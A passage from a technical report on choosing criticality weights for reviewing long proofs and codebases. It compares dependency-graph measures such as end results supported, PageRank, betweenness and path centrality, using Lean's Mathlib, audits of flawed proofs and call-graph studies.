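Birnbaum importance makes a poor criticality weight for a long proof. In the second version of the running example, the final theorem needs all 1,000 lemmas. If each lemma is independently 99.9% likely to be true, each has an importance of 0.37. If each is 99% likely to be true, the importance falls to about 1 in 23,000, because some other lemma is almost certainly false. An error in any lemma would still invalidate the proof, so a criticality weight should measure the most damage an error could do across all possible states of the other parts, which here is the loss of the whole theorem.

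Independence is a strong assumption, and Rausand warns that the usual definition doesn't apply when one cause can make several parts fail. Suppose two redundant proofs are each 90% likely to be valid. If their errors are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If a shared misunderstanding invalidates both 5% of the time, and independent errors account for the rest of each proof's 10% failure rate, both fail about 5.3% of the time. A second proof by the same author or AI model may therefore add much less protection than the formula for redundant parts suggests.

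### Why damage does not add up

Two false lemmas can remove support from the same results, so the total damage can be less than the sum of their weights. In the first version of the running example, each core lemma supports all 100 end results. If two core lemmas are false, their weights add up to 200, but only 100 results lose support. Ten false outer lemmas do less harm than one false core lemma. Each outer lemma supports one result, and each result uses nine on average, so if the outer lemmas are spread evenly, the ten errors remove support from between two and ten results.

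Redundancy has the opposite effect. If a result has two separate proofs, it is still proved when one contains an error, but not when both do. A reviewer who gave each proof a weight of zero, because neither matters alone, would never sample them and would miss errors in both. If each proof instead gets the result's full value as its weight, the damage can't exceed the sum of the weights. The same rule covers the core lemmas.

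Overlap between errors also affects repairs. When two errors each break the same theorem, correcting one halves the error count but leaves the theorem broken. A falling error count can therefore mislead about progress.

### Eleven defects in a computer-assisted proof

In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport cites evidence that about a third of published, refereed papers contain significant errors. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and the mistakes in all five were real. Neither figure measures how many conclusions failed as a result, which would require tracing which conclusions use the faulty parts.

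*Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (Zheng, 2026) audits a 2025 paper in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* that uses exact computer arithmetic to support a claim about the equations of fluid flow. Other work on whether fluids can develop singularities relies on that claim. In August 2026 Zheng compared the printed formulas with the released code and found 11 defects that affect the proof, along with many misprints. Zheng used an AI model to help search and confirmed each numerical defect with an exact, repeatable calculation.

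Zheng classified each slip by whether the computation relied on it. One printed sum starts at term 1 instead of term 0, but the code starts at 0, so the misprint is harmless. Another formula has two reversed signs. This looks like the same kind of slip, but the code follows that formula, so it uses a lower bound where the argument needs an upper bound.

Zheng calls the dependencies "more informative than the number of issues" and lists the faulty items behind each conclusion. The list below describes these items more plainly.

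| Conclusion | Faulty items it uses |
|---|---|
| A key difference is positive | An index off by one; a test that checks the wrong coefficient |
| Upper and lower bounds on two central functions | The same index error; too small an allowance for the omitted terms of a sum |
| The argument for short times | The faulty bounds in the row above; a further bound that uses the wrong end of a range |
| A bound on a derivative | A test five times too weak; an arithmetic slip; a missing term |
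| A value that the long-time argument needs | The same small allowance; a false inequality; two sums that the code never computes |
| The argument for long times | The same missing term; two reversed signs; a missing exponential factor |

The index error changes one position in an array but affects three of the six conclusions. The code allows 0.0002 for the omitted terms, but eleven of those terms alone add up to more. This allowance is too small, which affects four conclusions because the long-time argument uses the value in the fifth row. The test that checks the wrong coefficient directly affects only one conclusion. Correcting the index where it first occurs would also require recomputing everything that depends on it, because the code used the wrong value to build later bounds.

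In the fifth row, the false inequality and the two missing sums are independent defects, and either is enough to leave the value unproved. The final claim combines the short-time and long-time arguments, so it depends on all six conclusions, and one defect would have left it as unsupported as the eleven do. The number of defects still affects how much work the repair takes. Zheng found no evidence that the final claim is false, and plans to publish a simpler, corrected proof.

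### A flawed paper from 1970

In 1970 Noel Baker published a three-page paper with one theorem, about functions of complex numbers that are smooth everywhere but are not polynomials, such as eᶻ. He claimed that such a function can have at most one *completely invariant domain*, a region that the function never moves points into or out of. In 2016 Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the proof.

*On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions* (Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith, 2018) showed that Baker's argument cannot be repaired in its original form. Its key step implies that, of any two disjoint regions without holes, at least one has a disconnected preimage (the set of points that the function sends into the region). The paper proved that this is false even for eᶻ + z, which has infinitely many disjoint regions without holes, each with a connected preimage. Baker's theorem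 may still be true, but it needs a different kind of proof. *Sum of the exponential and a polynomial* (2024) still describes the question as open.

Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith then list five later results that relied on the flawed work and still hold. Three of these concern only functions with finitely many *singular values* (roughly, the values near which the function can't be reversed cleanly). The step that is false in general is true for those functions, and Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith prove it by another argument. A fourth result needs only a small change to its proof. The paper containing the fifth used Baker's theorem to prove a stronger lemma than it needed, and a weaker lemma that doesn't use the theorem still supports one of the paper's main results.

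Three papers, from 1983, 1994 and 1997, used Baker's theorem to prove a similar claim for functions on the plane with one point removed, and that claim is now open. No other paper cites those results, so the error did not spread further through them. Two theorems in a 2003 paper by Cao and Wang also relied on the flawed work. A later paper proves a more general version of one of them without relying on that work, although Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith still list both as open.

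Only one published theorem turned out to be false, and it affected no other papers because none use it. Baker's theorem may be true, but several others that rely on it are left unproved.

A dependency graph can't distinguish the results that survived from those that didn't, because both have arrows leading to the flawed work. Some results used only a special case of that work, or could do without it. Counting citations to whole papers would be even worse. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith note that some of the affected papers are very heavily cited, largely for other results that nobody doubts. In three of them, the flaw affects a single theorem or lemma.

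The graph also misses errors that spread when people copy an argument. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith found the same flaw in proofs in six papers, including Baker's own. Dierk Schleicher explains in Bayer and colleagues that some mathematicians found Baker's method so useful that they adapted and generalised it without noticing the mistake. If a proof copies an argument from another paper without citing that paper's theorem, the graph has no arrow from the copy to the original, and the copy adds nothing to the original's weight.

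## How can the importance of each lemma in a proof be measured?

Weighting a lemma by what relies on it requires a dependency graph, and reviewers can trust some graphs more than others. Lean produces a dependency graph as a by-product of checking a proof. For a written proof, a person or a language model has to work out the links from the text.

### Where the graph comes from

A Lean file consists of *declarations*, such as definitions and theorems. When Lean checks a proof, it expands the proof into a complete form that names every fact used. Other programs can read those names and build a graph of declarations, with an arrow for each fact used. This graph is often larger than the one a mathematician would draw. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for some basic lemmas about lists. The human plan has four nodes, while Lean's graph has seven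 because it includes items such as the definition of addition.

Lean's graph describes the Lean proof, which may not follow the written one. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof that if n is odd, n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The written proof sets n = 2k + 1, expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1, and rewrites this as 4k(k + 1) + 1. When an AI prover was free to use any earlier step, its Lean version derived the last line directly from n = 2k + 1. Nothing in the Lean proof uses the expansion, so the expansion would get a weight of zero, although a reader of the written proof relies on it. A reviewer checking the written proof therefore needs a graph of that proof.

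Mathematicians sometimes supply the links themselves, as in several large Lean projects that start from a written plan where each statement is tagged with the statements it uses. Without such tags, someone has to interpret the text, and *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) recommends recording the evidence for each interpretation. A phrase such as "by Lemma 3" is easy to interpret, but "arguing as before" is not. The same paper draws arrows from a fact to the results that use it, while Li and colleagues' graph draws them the other way. A program that confuses the two conventions will count dependencies instead of dependents, which is the mistake in the code checker on Glama.

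*TheoremGraph* (2026) used software to extract 18.3 million links among 11.7 million theorem-like statements in papers. A separate language model judged the results on 500 papers and accepted 98.8% of the links labelled "deterministic". Other links come from looser cues, such as a reference in a nearby sentence. The 98.8% measures *precision*, the share of extracted links that are real, but mathematicians didn't do the judging. It doesn't measure *recall*, the share of real links that the software found.

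Recall matters more than precision for checking, because a missing link between steps can leave the checker unable to verify a step, while an extra link only makes it read one more step than necessary. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models could identify the earlier steps that each step of a solution uses. Larger models in the same family had between 8.2% and 32.2% higher recall. One way of prompting the models made them mark too many steps, often because they listed indirect dependencies as direct ones.

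These tests used step-by-step solutions to maths problems, which are much more orderly than research papers. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, consider extraction too unreliable for loosely written arguments, so they check those a paragraph at a time and give the checker everything that came before. Cabral and colleagues have a language model draw the graph, and a program then rejects graphs with loops or steps that lead nowhere. They validated the graphs for their 184 test proofs by hand, but do not separately report how accurate the model's graphs were. The proofs are also for undergraduate problems, and their graphs average only 8.4 nodes. Nobody has shown how well extraction works on a long research proof, so a reviewer should spot-check the links before relying on weights computed from them.

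### Five scores for five lemmas

Suppose a short paper proves two theorems with the help of five lemmas.

- Theorem 1 uses lemmas C, D and E.
- Theorem 2 uses lemma B.
- Lemma D uses B and C, lemma E uses C, and lemma B uses A.

The simplest score is the number of *direct uses*, which is the number of arrows that point at a lemma. The *number of dependents* also counts indirect uses. *End results supported* counts only the theorems among those dependents. If some end results matter more than others, the count becomes a sum of values,

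w(i) = Σ vₖ, summed over the end results k that depend on unit i.

*PageRank*, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages, gives a high score to a unit that other high-scoring units use. Imagine a reader who starts at a random unit, follows one of its arrows with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random unit. A unit's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run:

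PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/out(j), summed over the units j that use i.

Here N is the number of units and out(j) is the number of arrows leaving unit j. A reader who reaches a unit with no outgoing arrows also jumps at random, which raises all the scores by the same factor.

*Betweenness* measures how often a unit lies on the shortest path between two others. If σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | i) is the number of those that pass through i, the score is

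Σ σ(s, t | i)/σ(s, t), summed over all pairs s and t that have a path between them and don't include i.

The table gives the scores, with PageRank scaled so that each theorem scores 1.

| Lemma | Direct uses | Dependents | End results supported | PageRank | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.04 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.40 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.92 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 2 |
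| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0 |

An error in A removes support from both theorems, while an error in C removes support from only one. Yet a reviewer who samples lemmas in proportion to their direct uses is three times as likely to pick C as A. The auditors' bound also fails, because lemma A has a recorded size of 1 but can do damage of 2. Its tainting can therefore reach 200%, and the bound allows at most 100%.

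Betweenness is worse because lemma A depends on no other unit, so it can't lie between two others and scores zero. Like an entry recorded at zero dollars, it would never be sampled, although both theorems depend on it. PageRank puts A first but ranks C above B, even though an error in B does twice the damage.

If every theorem counts as 1, a lemma's number of dependents is at least the number of end results it supports, because those results are among its dependents. The number of dependents is therefore a safe but wasteful weight. The dependents add up to 12 and the end results to 7, so 5 units of weight represent damage that can't occur.

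Counting routes to the end results also gives misleading scores. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2014) defines such a score by adding up the scores of all the units that use a lemma. If the two theorems each start with a score of 1, C scores 3 and A scores 2, because three routes lead from C to the same theorem. Kaliszyk and Urban wanted to find lemmas that would help automated provers, and lemmas with many routes to other results are useful for that. Their main quality score also multiplies by a count of the lemma's own dependencies, so a lemma like A that depends on nothing would score zero unless it were an axiom.

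The number of end results that depend on a lemma is also unaffected by the most common extraction mistake, which is listing an indirect dependency as a direct one. If a language model wrongly lists Lemma A as a direct dependency of Theorem 2, which uses A only through B, the number of direct uses of A doubles, but the same theorems still depend on it. Missing a link is worse. If the model overlooks the link from B to A, then A scores zero on every measure except PageRank, where it drops to the minimum. Reviewers should therefore check by hand any lemma that nothing seems to use, because it is probably there for a reason.

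### The most-used facts in Lean's library

Li and colleagues calculated several of these scores for the February 2026 version of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Their graph has 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links. Lean's compiler inserted 74.2% of the links, so they don't appear in the source code. When a mathematician writes a + 0 = a, for example, the compiler adds references to the general notion of addition, to the rule that turns the symbol 0 into a number, and to facts about the type of number involved.

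The median declaration has one direct use, and the mean is 27. The rule for reading numerals has the most uses, at 89,936. Eq.refl, the fact that everything equals itself, is second, with 69,580. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classic result of number theory, is not in the top 100.

Different declarations rank highest on the other scores. The basic definition of a category leads the PageRank list because tens of thousands of declarations in category theory depend on it. The betweenness list is mostly steps in the construction of the real numbers, which connect algebra to analysis. No declaration is in the top ten on all three lists. Li and colleagues conclude that such scores track technical usefulness rather than mathematical depth.

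If a reviewer sampled Mathlib in proportion to direct uses, about 7% of the draws would land on just ten declarations, most of them language machinery. One of these is Eq.refl, which states that everything equals itself. Its high weight accurately reflects the damage an error would do, since a false Eq.refl would ruin almost the whole library. But nobody doubts Eq.refl, and sampling it uses up draws that could go to a definition someone wrote last month. Reviewers can avoid this by deciding in advance which foundations they trust and leaving them out of the graph.

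Sampling by direct uses also gives too little weight to some results. Within Mathlib, 44.8% of theorems have no uses, so a reviewer who sampled this way would never see them. Other projects rely on some of these theorems. Others are copies that Lean made automatically by turning a theorem about multiplication into a matching one about addition. Reviewers can't tell the two kinds apart from the graph, so they have to name the end results themselves.

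The labels authors give their results are not a reliable measure of importance. Lean lets an author call a result either a "theorem" or a "lemma" and treats both the same way. Li and colleagues found that results labelled as theorems had 5.16 direct uses on average, compared with 3.52 for lemmas, but that over a third of the labelled theorems had none.

Li and colleagues also removed declarations one at a time to see how many others would be cut off from the rest of the library. Of the 30 declarations with the highest PageRank, Eq.refl had the largest effect when removed, cutting off only six others. They attribute this resilience to redundancy in mathematics, where a fact usually has several proofs.

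The test counts a declaration as cut off only if no chain of links, followed in either direction, still joins it to the main body. The median declaration uses 19 others, so it usually stays joined after losing one, even though its proof no longer works as written. Staying joined therefore doesn't show that a declaration can do without the lemma it lost. More than a fifth of the library uses Eq.refl directly. Some of those proofs may have easy replacements, but finding out would require proving the results again without it.

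### Checking meaning when software has checked the logic

Lean has checked every proof step in Mathlib, which leaves people to check whether the statements and definitions mean what their authors intended. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system asked to formalise 3/2 = 1.5. If the system doesn't specify the type of number, Lean assumes natural numbers, for which division rounds down. The statement can then become 3/2 = 1, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Missing assumptions and unusual definitions cause similar mismatches.

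The compiler fills in details like the number type in this example, so a reviewer who deleted all the compiler's links to get rid of Eq.refl would also delete the evidence of this error.

Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, draws the dependency graph of a Lean project. Its main algorithm, Lean Compass, finds the declarations that a person still needs to read. It uses the distinction between a declaration's *type* and its *value*. The type of a theorem is its statement, and the value is its proof. For a function that doubles a number, the type specifies that the input and output are numbers, and the value is the formula n + n. Lean Compass works in five steps.

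1. It builds the graph of the project's own declarations. It leaves out Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which it treats as trusted.
2. It labels each link by whether the link starts at a theorem or a definition, whether it comes from the type or the value, and whether it ends at a theorem or a definition. This gives eight kinds of link.
3. It deletes the two kinds that come from the value of a theorem, which are the links from proofs.
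4. It starts at the theorems that the reviewer has chosen, follows the remaining links and collects every declaration it reaches.
5. It adds all the project's axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, and if a theorem uses an axiom only in its proof, step 3 will have hidden it.

Yanahama and Sannai argue that if every collected declaration and the trusted libraries mean what they should, then the chosen theorems mean what their authors intended. A theorem's meaning depends only on its statement, so the algorithm can delete links from proofs without changing that meaning. It keeps all links from statements, and all links from definitions because the body of a definition is part of its meaning.

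For example, suppose a proof introduces an auxiliary function that the author has defined incorrectly. Lean has checked the proof with the function as defined, so the theorem is still true. The error would matter only if the function appeared in the theorem's statement, and then the algorithm would have kept it.

The argument doesn't show that the deleted declarations mean what they should. Anyone who wants to use a deleted lemma as a result in its own right has to add it to the chosen theorems and run the algorithm again. Lean also lets authors leave placeholders for missing proofs, so a reviewer must separately confirm that the proofs are complete.

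If the two theorems in the five-lemma example were proved in Lean, all five lemmas would appear only inside proofs. Lean Compass would keep the two theorems and any definitions in their statements but delete every link to the lemmas, so Lemma A's weight would fall from 2 to 0.

Yanahama and Sannai ran the algorithm on 38 theorems from six projects. For each theorem, they compared the number of declarations it depends on with the number that a person still has to read.

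| Project | Average reduction | Example theorem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | over 99% | Version with a medium-strength error term | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | The classical theorem | 1,963 | 5 |
| Brownian motion (a model of random movement) | 94.4% | The constructed process is a Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69.0% | Wick's theorem | 196 | 94 |
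| Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | A step due to Wiles and Taylor | 31 | 1 |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 27.3% | A lemma on one encoding scheme | 45 | 22 |

Reductions are large where most declarations are theorems and small where most are definitions. The XMSS project consists mainly of chains of definitions, each affecting the meaning of the next. The share of definitions matters more than project size, and reductions within the Fermat project alone range from 30.4% to 96.8%.

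These figures count declarations, and Yanahama and Sannai have not measured how much reading time the tool saves. Reading time may fall by less, because a definition of an unfamiliar object can take longer to judge than a routine lemma. The number of declarations left to read also depends on what the reviewer trusts. A reviewer who trusts Mathlib and the standard library needs to read only one declaration for the prime number theorem, because its statement uses nothing else. The ten OpenAI proofs described earlier leave more to read because they have 218 terms of their own.

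### Weights for written and machine-checked proofs

For a written proof, the best weight for a lemma is the number of end results it supports, or their total value if some matter more than others. Reviewers should compute this weight from the dependency graph of the written argument, leaving out published results they are willing to trust. They start at each end result, follow the arrows to the lemmas it depends on, directly or indirectly, and add the result's value to each one. Unlike Birnbaum importance, this weight requires no estimate of how likely each lemma is to be true.

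When a paper has a single final theorem, this weight is the same for every lemma the theorem needs, as in the second version of the running example. Breaking the tie with PageRank would lower the chance of selecting the lowest-ranked lemma, making an error there harder to find even though it can do just as much damage as one in a higher-ranked lemma.

For a machine-checked proof, reviewers can count end results in the same way, but on the pruned graph that Lean Compass produces. They would run the algorithm once for each end result and count how many of the resulting sets contain each declaration. A definition that affects the meaning of 40 theorems would get a weight of 40, and a lemma that appears only in proofs would get zero. Yanahama and Sannai note that running the algorithm on several theorems together gives the same declarations as combining the separate runs, so the separate runs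 don't miss any.

Most machine-checked theorems may not need sampling. For 33 of the 38 theorems in the test, the collected set has at most 27 declarations, few enough for someone to read them all. Weights become useful for larger sets, such as the 94 declarations collected for Wick's theorem, or for a library with hundreds of end results.

In many projects, some lemmas will be proved in Lean and others only on paper. A lemma proved in Lean keeps its weight in the written argument, but checking it means confirming that the Lean statement matches the written one.

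### Where to cut a proof into lemmas

All these weights depend on how the proof is divided into units, which can be done in very different ways. Flyspeck, the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, has 23,323 named theorems in the version that Kaliszyk and Urban studied. Counting every basic logical step instead gives 1.7 billion units, and an intermediate level of detail gives about a million. Cabral and colleagues note that even a short calculation such as 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 can count as one step or two.

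Naming a lemma changes the scores even when the mathematics stays the same. Suppose four theorems each repeat the same short argument from three facts, which makes 12 links. If the author turns the argument into a lemma, three links connect it to the facts and four connect the theorems to it, for a total of 7. Kaliszyk and Urban give the general rule that naming a lemma with D dependencies and U users removes D × U − D − U links.

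In this example, each of the three facts drops from four direct uses to one. An author could therefore make a doubtful fact look unimportant by tidying the paper, perhaps without meaning to. The number of dependents rises slightly because the new lemma is a dependent too, while the number of end results supported stays at four. The new lemma also gets a weight of four, which increases the total weight and so affects how many draws a reviewer needs.

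Merging lemmas can change which assumptions each result appears to need. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) considers a three-step proof in which the first step uses one assumption, the second uses another and the third uses none. If the author merges the first two steps into one lemma, the lemma appears to need both assumptions, and readers can no longer see that each step uses only one.

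The same thing happens in the five-lemma example if the author combines A and C into one lemma. Theorem 2 needs only the part from A, but the graph shows it relying on the whole lemma. The combined lemma therefore has a weight of 2, even though an error in the part from C can damage only Theorem 1. This weight is safe because it overstates the damage, but each check now covers two arguments instead of one. Baker's theorem had a similar effect on a larger scale, since some results that cited it needed only a special case.

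Very coarse units can remove the differences between weights. A Lean file that needs one fact from another file has to import the whole file. Li and colleagues found that the median file uses 1.6% of what it imports, so a graph of files would show far more dependence than there is. They also sorted Mathlib's declarations into 10,097 groups by the first two parts of their names. Some groups depended on each other in a loop. For instance, a fact about natural numbers used one about integers, while another fact about integers used one about natural numbers. The largest set of mutually dependent groups contained 58% of all groups. Every group in such a set supports the same end results, so they would get the same weight.

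When units are very small, the links between them are harder to extract from ordinary prose. Fang and colleagues recommend single steps for formal or tightly structured arguments and whole paragraphs for loose ones. For a written proof, the author's own lemmas are usually a reasonable starting point. Reviewers can split a lemma that combines separate claims, but they should do so before computing the weights so that nobody can adjust the splits after seeing which units were sampled.

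## How can the importance of each function in a codebase be measured?

A function's weight, like a lemma's, is the total value of the end results that depend on it. In a written proof, the hard part is extracting these dependencies from prose. Most dependencies are explicit in source code, but some important ones exist only while the program runs.

### The call graph and its gaps

A *call graph* has one node for each function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. Analysis tools usually build it from the source code without running it, which gives a *static* call graph. The graph is *sound* if it includes every call that any run of the program could make. Few tools achieve this, because some calls are determined only while the program is running.

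*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) compared the calls Java programs made when run with the static call graphs from three widely used tools. It found 1,459 calls that happened but were missing from a graph. On the same 28 real-world programs, WALA missed 241 calls, OPAL 507 and Soot 606. These counts are too low because they leave out calls made by Java's own library and any call that the test inputs didn't trigger.

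One common cause is a program that loads code by a name stored in a variable. OPAL can follow a call to code loaded by name only if the name is written out in the source. Java also creates an error object automatically when certain operations fail, without a visible call. WALA's maintainers told Rafieian and colleagues that they leave out these calls on purpose.

The problem affects Android apps as well as Java desktop programs. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites an earlier comparison that found missing calls in 62 of 92 apps.

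Other links are missing because they aren't calls at all. The table gives examples from the lender's software.

| Type of link | Example | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic call | The program loads a statement layout by a name stored in a variable | The layout function seems to have no callers and gets a weight of zero |
| Shared data | An import function saves each loan's start date, and the interest function reads it later | The import function gets no weight from the statement |
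| Configuration | A settings file holds the interest rate | The file isn't a function, so it has no node and no weight |
| Timing | A nightly job updates balances while the statement function is reading them | The job gets no weight from the statement |

In each case the weight is too low, so the auditors' bound no longer holds.

A missing link also lowers the weight of every function beneath it. If the statement reached the interest function only through a dynamic call that the graph missed, the interest function's weight would fall from 1 to 0 and the day counter's from 2 to 1. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) also describes calls that are missing from a graph only because other calls are missing.

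Reviewers can fill many of these gaps by adding the calls they observe at runtime to the static graph. They can also give settings files and shared data their own nodes, with arrows from each function that reads the data to the data's node, and from that node to each function that writes the data. For calls that neither method finds, Rafieian and colleagues modified the three tools to print a warning wherever a tool can't resolve a call. When tested on programs that hadn't been used to write them, the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missing calls.

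### Loops of functions

Functions can call each other in a loop. For example, a function that calculates a loan's balance might call one that calculates late fees, which calls the balance function for the previous month. Like Mathlib's mutually dependent groups, the functions in a loop all support the same end results.

The usual solution is to merge each loop into a single node before computing weights. Every function in the loop then gets the merged node's weight, but a reviewer can still check the functions one at a time. *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks* (Sabrin and Dovrolis, 2017) does this for two programs. Merging loses very little detail in both because the loops are small. The call graph of OpenSSH, a tool for secure remote login, had 3 loops averaging 2.5 functions each, and that of Apache Math, a Java library, had 24 loops averaging 3.2.

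### Path centrality and the hourglass

Some functions have far more callers than others. Narayan, Gopinath and Sridhar (2008), in *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, studied the call graphs of 35 open-source programs. They found that programmers avoid very long functions, which limits how many calls a function makes, but that nothing similar limits how many callers it has. They concluded that testing all functions equally "is bound to fail", and proposed spending more time on central functions. They measured centrality by betweenness, which would give the lender's day counter a score of zero.

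Sabrin and Dovrolis prefer *path centrality*. A path starts at an end result and follows calls down to a function that calls nothing. The path centrality of a function v is the number of paths that pass through it:

P(v) = (routes from end results down to v) × (routes from v down to the bottom).

They then looked for what they call the core, the smallest set of functions that covers most of the paths. A greedy method approximates the core by repeatedly picking the function with the highest path centrality, removing it and recalculating the scores.

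In OpenSSH, 3 of the 1,300 functions cover 80% of the paths. These three send and receive network packets and run commands. In Apache Math, 9 of the 6,685 functions cover the same share. Sabrin and Dovrolis compare this structure to an hourglass, with many functions at the top and bottom and few in the middle.

The waist can be in the middle of the graph or near the bottom. On a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the OpenSSH core has an average position of 0.50, while the Apache Math core, which consists largely of basic operations such as floating-point arithmetic, is at 0.12. Only 35% of the functions on OpenSSH's paths, and 21% of those on Apache Math's, can reach the core or be reached from it. A reviewer who checked only the core would leave many end results with none of their supporting functions checked.

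Path centrality is a safe sampling weight if all end results are worth the same and the graph is complete. Every end result that depends on a function adds at least one path, so the score is never lower than the number of end results supported, but it can be much higher. In the five-lemma example, lemmas D and E each support only Theorem 1, yet D scores 2 and E scores 1 because D has two routes to the bottom. Relying on more lemmas doesn't make an error in D more damaging. In OpenSSH, sampling by path centrality would give at least about 7% of the draws to the three core functions.

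Before calculating these scores, Sabrin and Dovrolis deleted OpenSSH's functions for logging, debugging and reporting errors, which score highly because so many functions call them but are not very informative about how the program is organised. That was reasonable for a study of program structure, but before deleting such functions, a reviewer has to know whether an error in one could change an end result.

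### Breaking functions on purpose

Programmers can test a function's importance directly by putting a fault into it, running the program and recording whether the output changes. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many small changes, such as replacing + with − or < with ≤, and runs the program's tests after each one. Programmers usually do this to find weak tests, since a fault that no test detects may point to a gap, but the results also show which functions influence which outputs.

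In 1992 the software researcher Jeffrey Voas split a fault's effect into three steps. The program has to reach the faulty code (*execution*), the fault has to produce a wrong value (*infection*), and the wrong value has to carry through to the output (*propagation*). If testers measure how often each step happens among the runs that passed the previous one, the product of the three rates is the share of runs with a wrong output.

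Suppose the lender's software has grown to 200 functions and 20 end results. A logging function records what the program does, and 150 functions call it. Another function checks that a bank account belongs to the borrower before the lender pays out a loan, and only the payout function calls it. A tester replays 1,000 recorded requests, of which 40 are payouts and 5 of those name the wrong account. The tester then changes the logging function to record the wrong time and the account check to approve every account.

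| | Logging function | Account check |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that call it | 150 | 1 |
| End results that depend on it | 20 | 1 |
| Execution | 100% | 4% |
| Infection | 100% | 12.5% |
| Propagation | 0% | 100% |
| Runs with a wrong end result | 0% | 0.5% |

Weights based on the number of end results make the logging function 20 times as likely to be sampled as the account check. But the fault in the logging function changed nothing a customer would see, while the fault in the account check sent five loans to the wrong accounts.

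Part of the problem is that the count gives a late reminder the same weight as a lost loan. Suppose errors in payouts could cost $1,000,000 and errors in each of the other 19 results could cost $10,000. The account check then has a weight of $1,000,000 and the logging function $1,190,000, so they are almost equally likely to be sampled.

Using the last row of the table as the weights would be a mistake, because the logging function's zero is its score for one particular fault. A different fault might crash the program whenever a customer's name contains an unusual character, which would affect all 20 end results. The function can safely get a weight of zero if the programmers change the code so that a logging failure can't stop or delay anything else, and if nobody relies on the log itself.

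The account check could also have scored zero. If 0.5% of requests name the wrong account, a replay of 100 requests has about a 61% chance of including none of them. Safety checks exist for rare cases, so ordinary traffic makes them look unimportant. Testers can avoid this by including requests that each check should reject.

### Using faults to test the graph

In *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016) tested how well call graphs predict the damage a fault causes. They put about 17,000 faults into 10 Java projects and, for each one, compared the tests that failed with the tests that the graph connected to the faulty function.

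They tried several versions of the graph. The basic version had only direct calls. Another added *inheritance*, which matters when code calls a function on a general type of object, such as a calendar, and the program runs a specific type's version of that function. The fullest version also linked functions that read or write the same stored values. The table gives results for faults in arithmetic. The first figure in each cell is the share of faults for which the graph's predictions included every failing test, and the second is the average share of predicted tests that failed.

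| Project | Calls only | With inheritance | With inheritance and shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joda-Time (dates and times) | 33% / 82% | 87% / 28% | 89% / 26% |
| Gson (data conversion) | 60% / 17% | 99% / 9% | 99% / 7% |
| Apache Collections (data structures) | 43% / 89% | 44% / 77% | 49% / 58% |

Musco and colleagues conclude that the basic graph best balances missed tests against false alarms. For sampling weights, however, missed links matter more than extra ones, as they do in proofs. The fullest graph is therefore best for this purpose, although it still missed at least one failing test for about half of the arithmetic faults in Apache Collections.

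The figures leave out faults that no test caught, so they describe only damage that the tests could detect. Some of the failures were also unrelated to the faults. Musco and colleagues ran tests in parallel, and in one project the tests interfered with each other because they used the same files. Call graphs don't include this kind of timing dependency.

Fault experiments are therefore most useful for raising weights. If a fault in a function changes an end result that the graph doesn't connect to that function, the reviewer has found a missing link and should add it. If nothing changes, the reviewer should keep the existing links, because a different fault or input might have had an effect.

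Testing faults is slow mainly because the program has to run again for each one. The projects' test suites took between 3 and 387 seconds, and at 387 seconds each, testing 3,000 faults one at a time would take over 13 days. Predicting a fault's effect from a finished graph took less than a twentieth of a second.

### Are central functions more likely to be wrong?

A weight should measure how much harm an error would do, not how likely the error is. The two differ for Eq.refl in Lean's library, for example. Some tools, such as *Assay*, combine them by adding an indicator of likely errors (recent changes) to an indicator of harm (the number of modules that use the code).

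Zimmermann and Nagappan (2008) compared measures of a file's position in the dependency graph of Windows Server 2003 with measures of its code complexity. The graph measures identified 60% of the program files that Windows developers considered critical, and the complexity measures identified 30%, figures also reported in *Survey of Graph Analysis Applications* (Hegeman and Iosup, 2018). This kind of criticality is closer to the harm a defect would cause than to the likelihood of one. For predicting defects, the graph measures found only about 10 percentage points more of the defective files.

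Premraj and Herzig did not find this advantage in a later study (2011) that trained models on some projects and tested them on others. According to *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017), they compared 25 graph measures with 9 ordinary code measures and found no significant difference between the two sets. Using both together gave worse predictions. A graph position linked to defects in one project may therefore not be linked to them in another.

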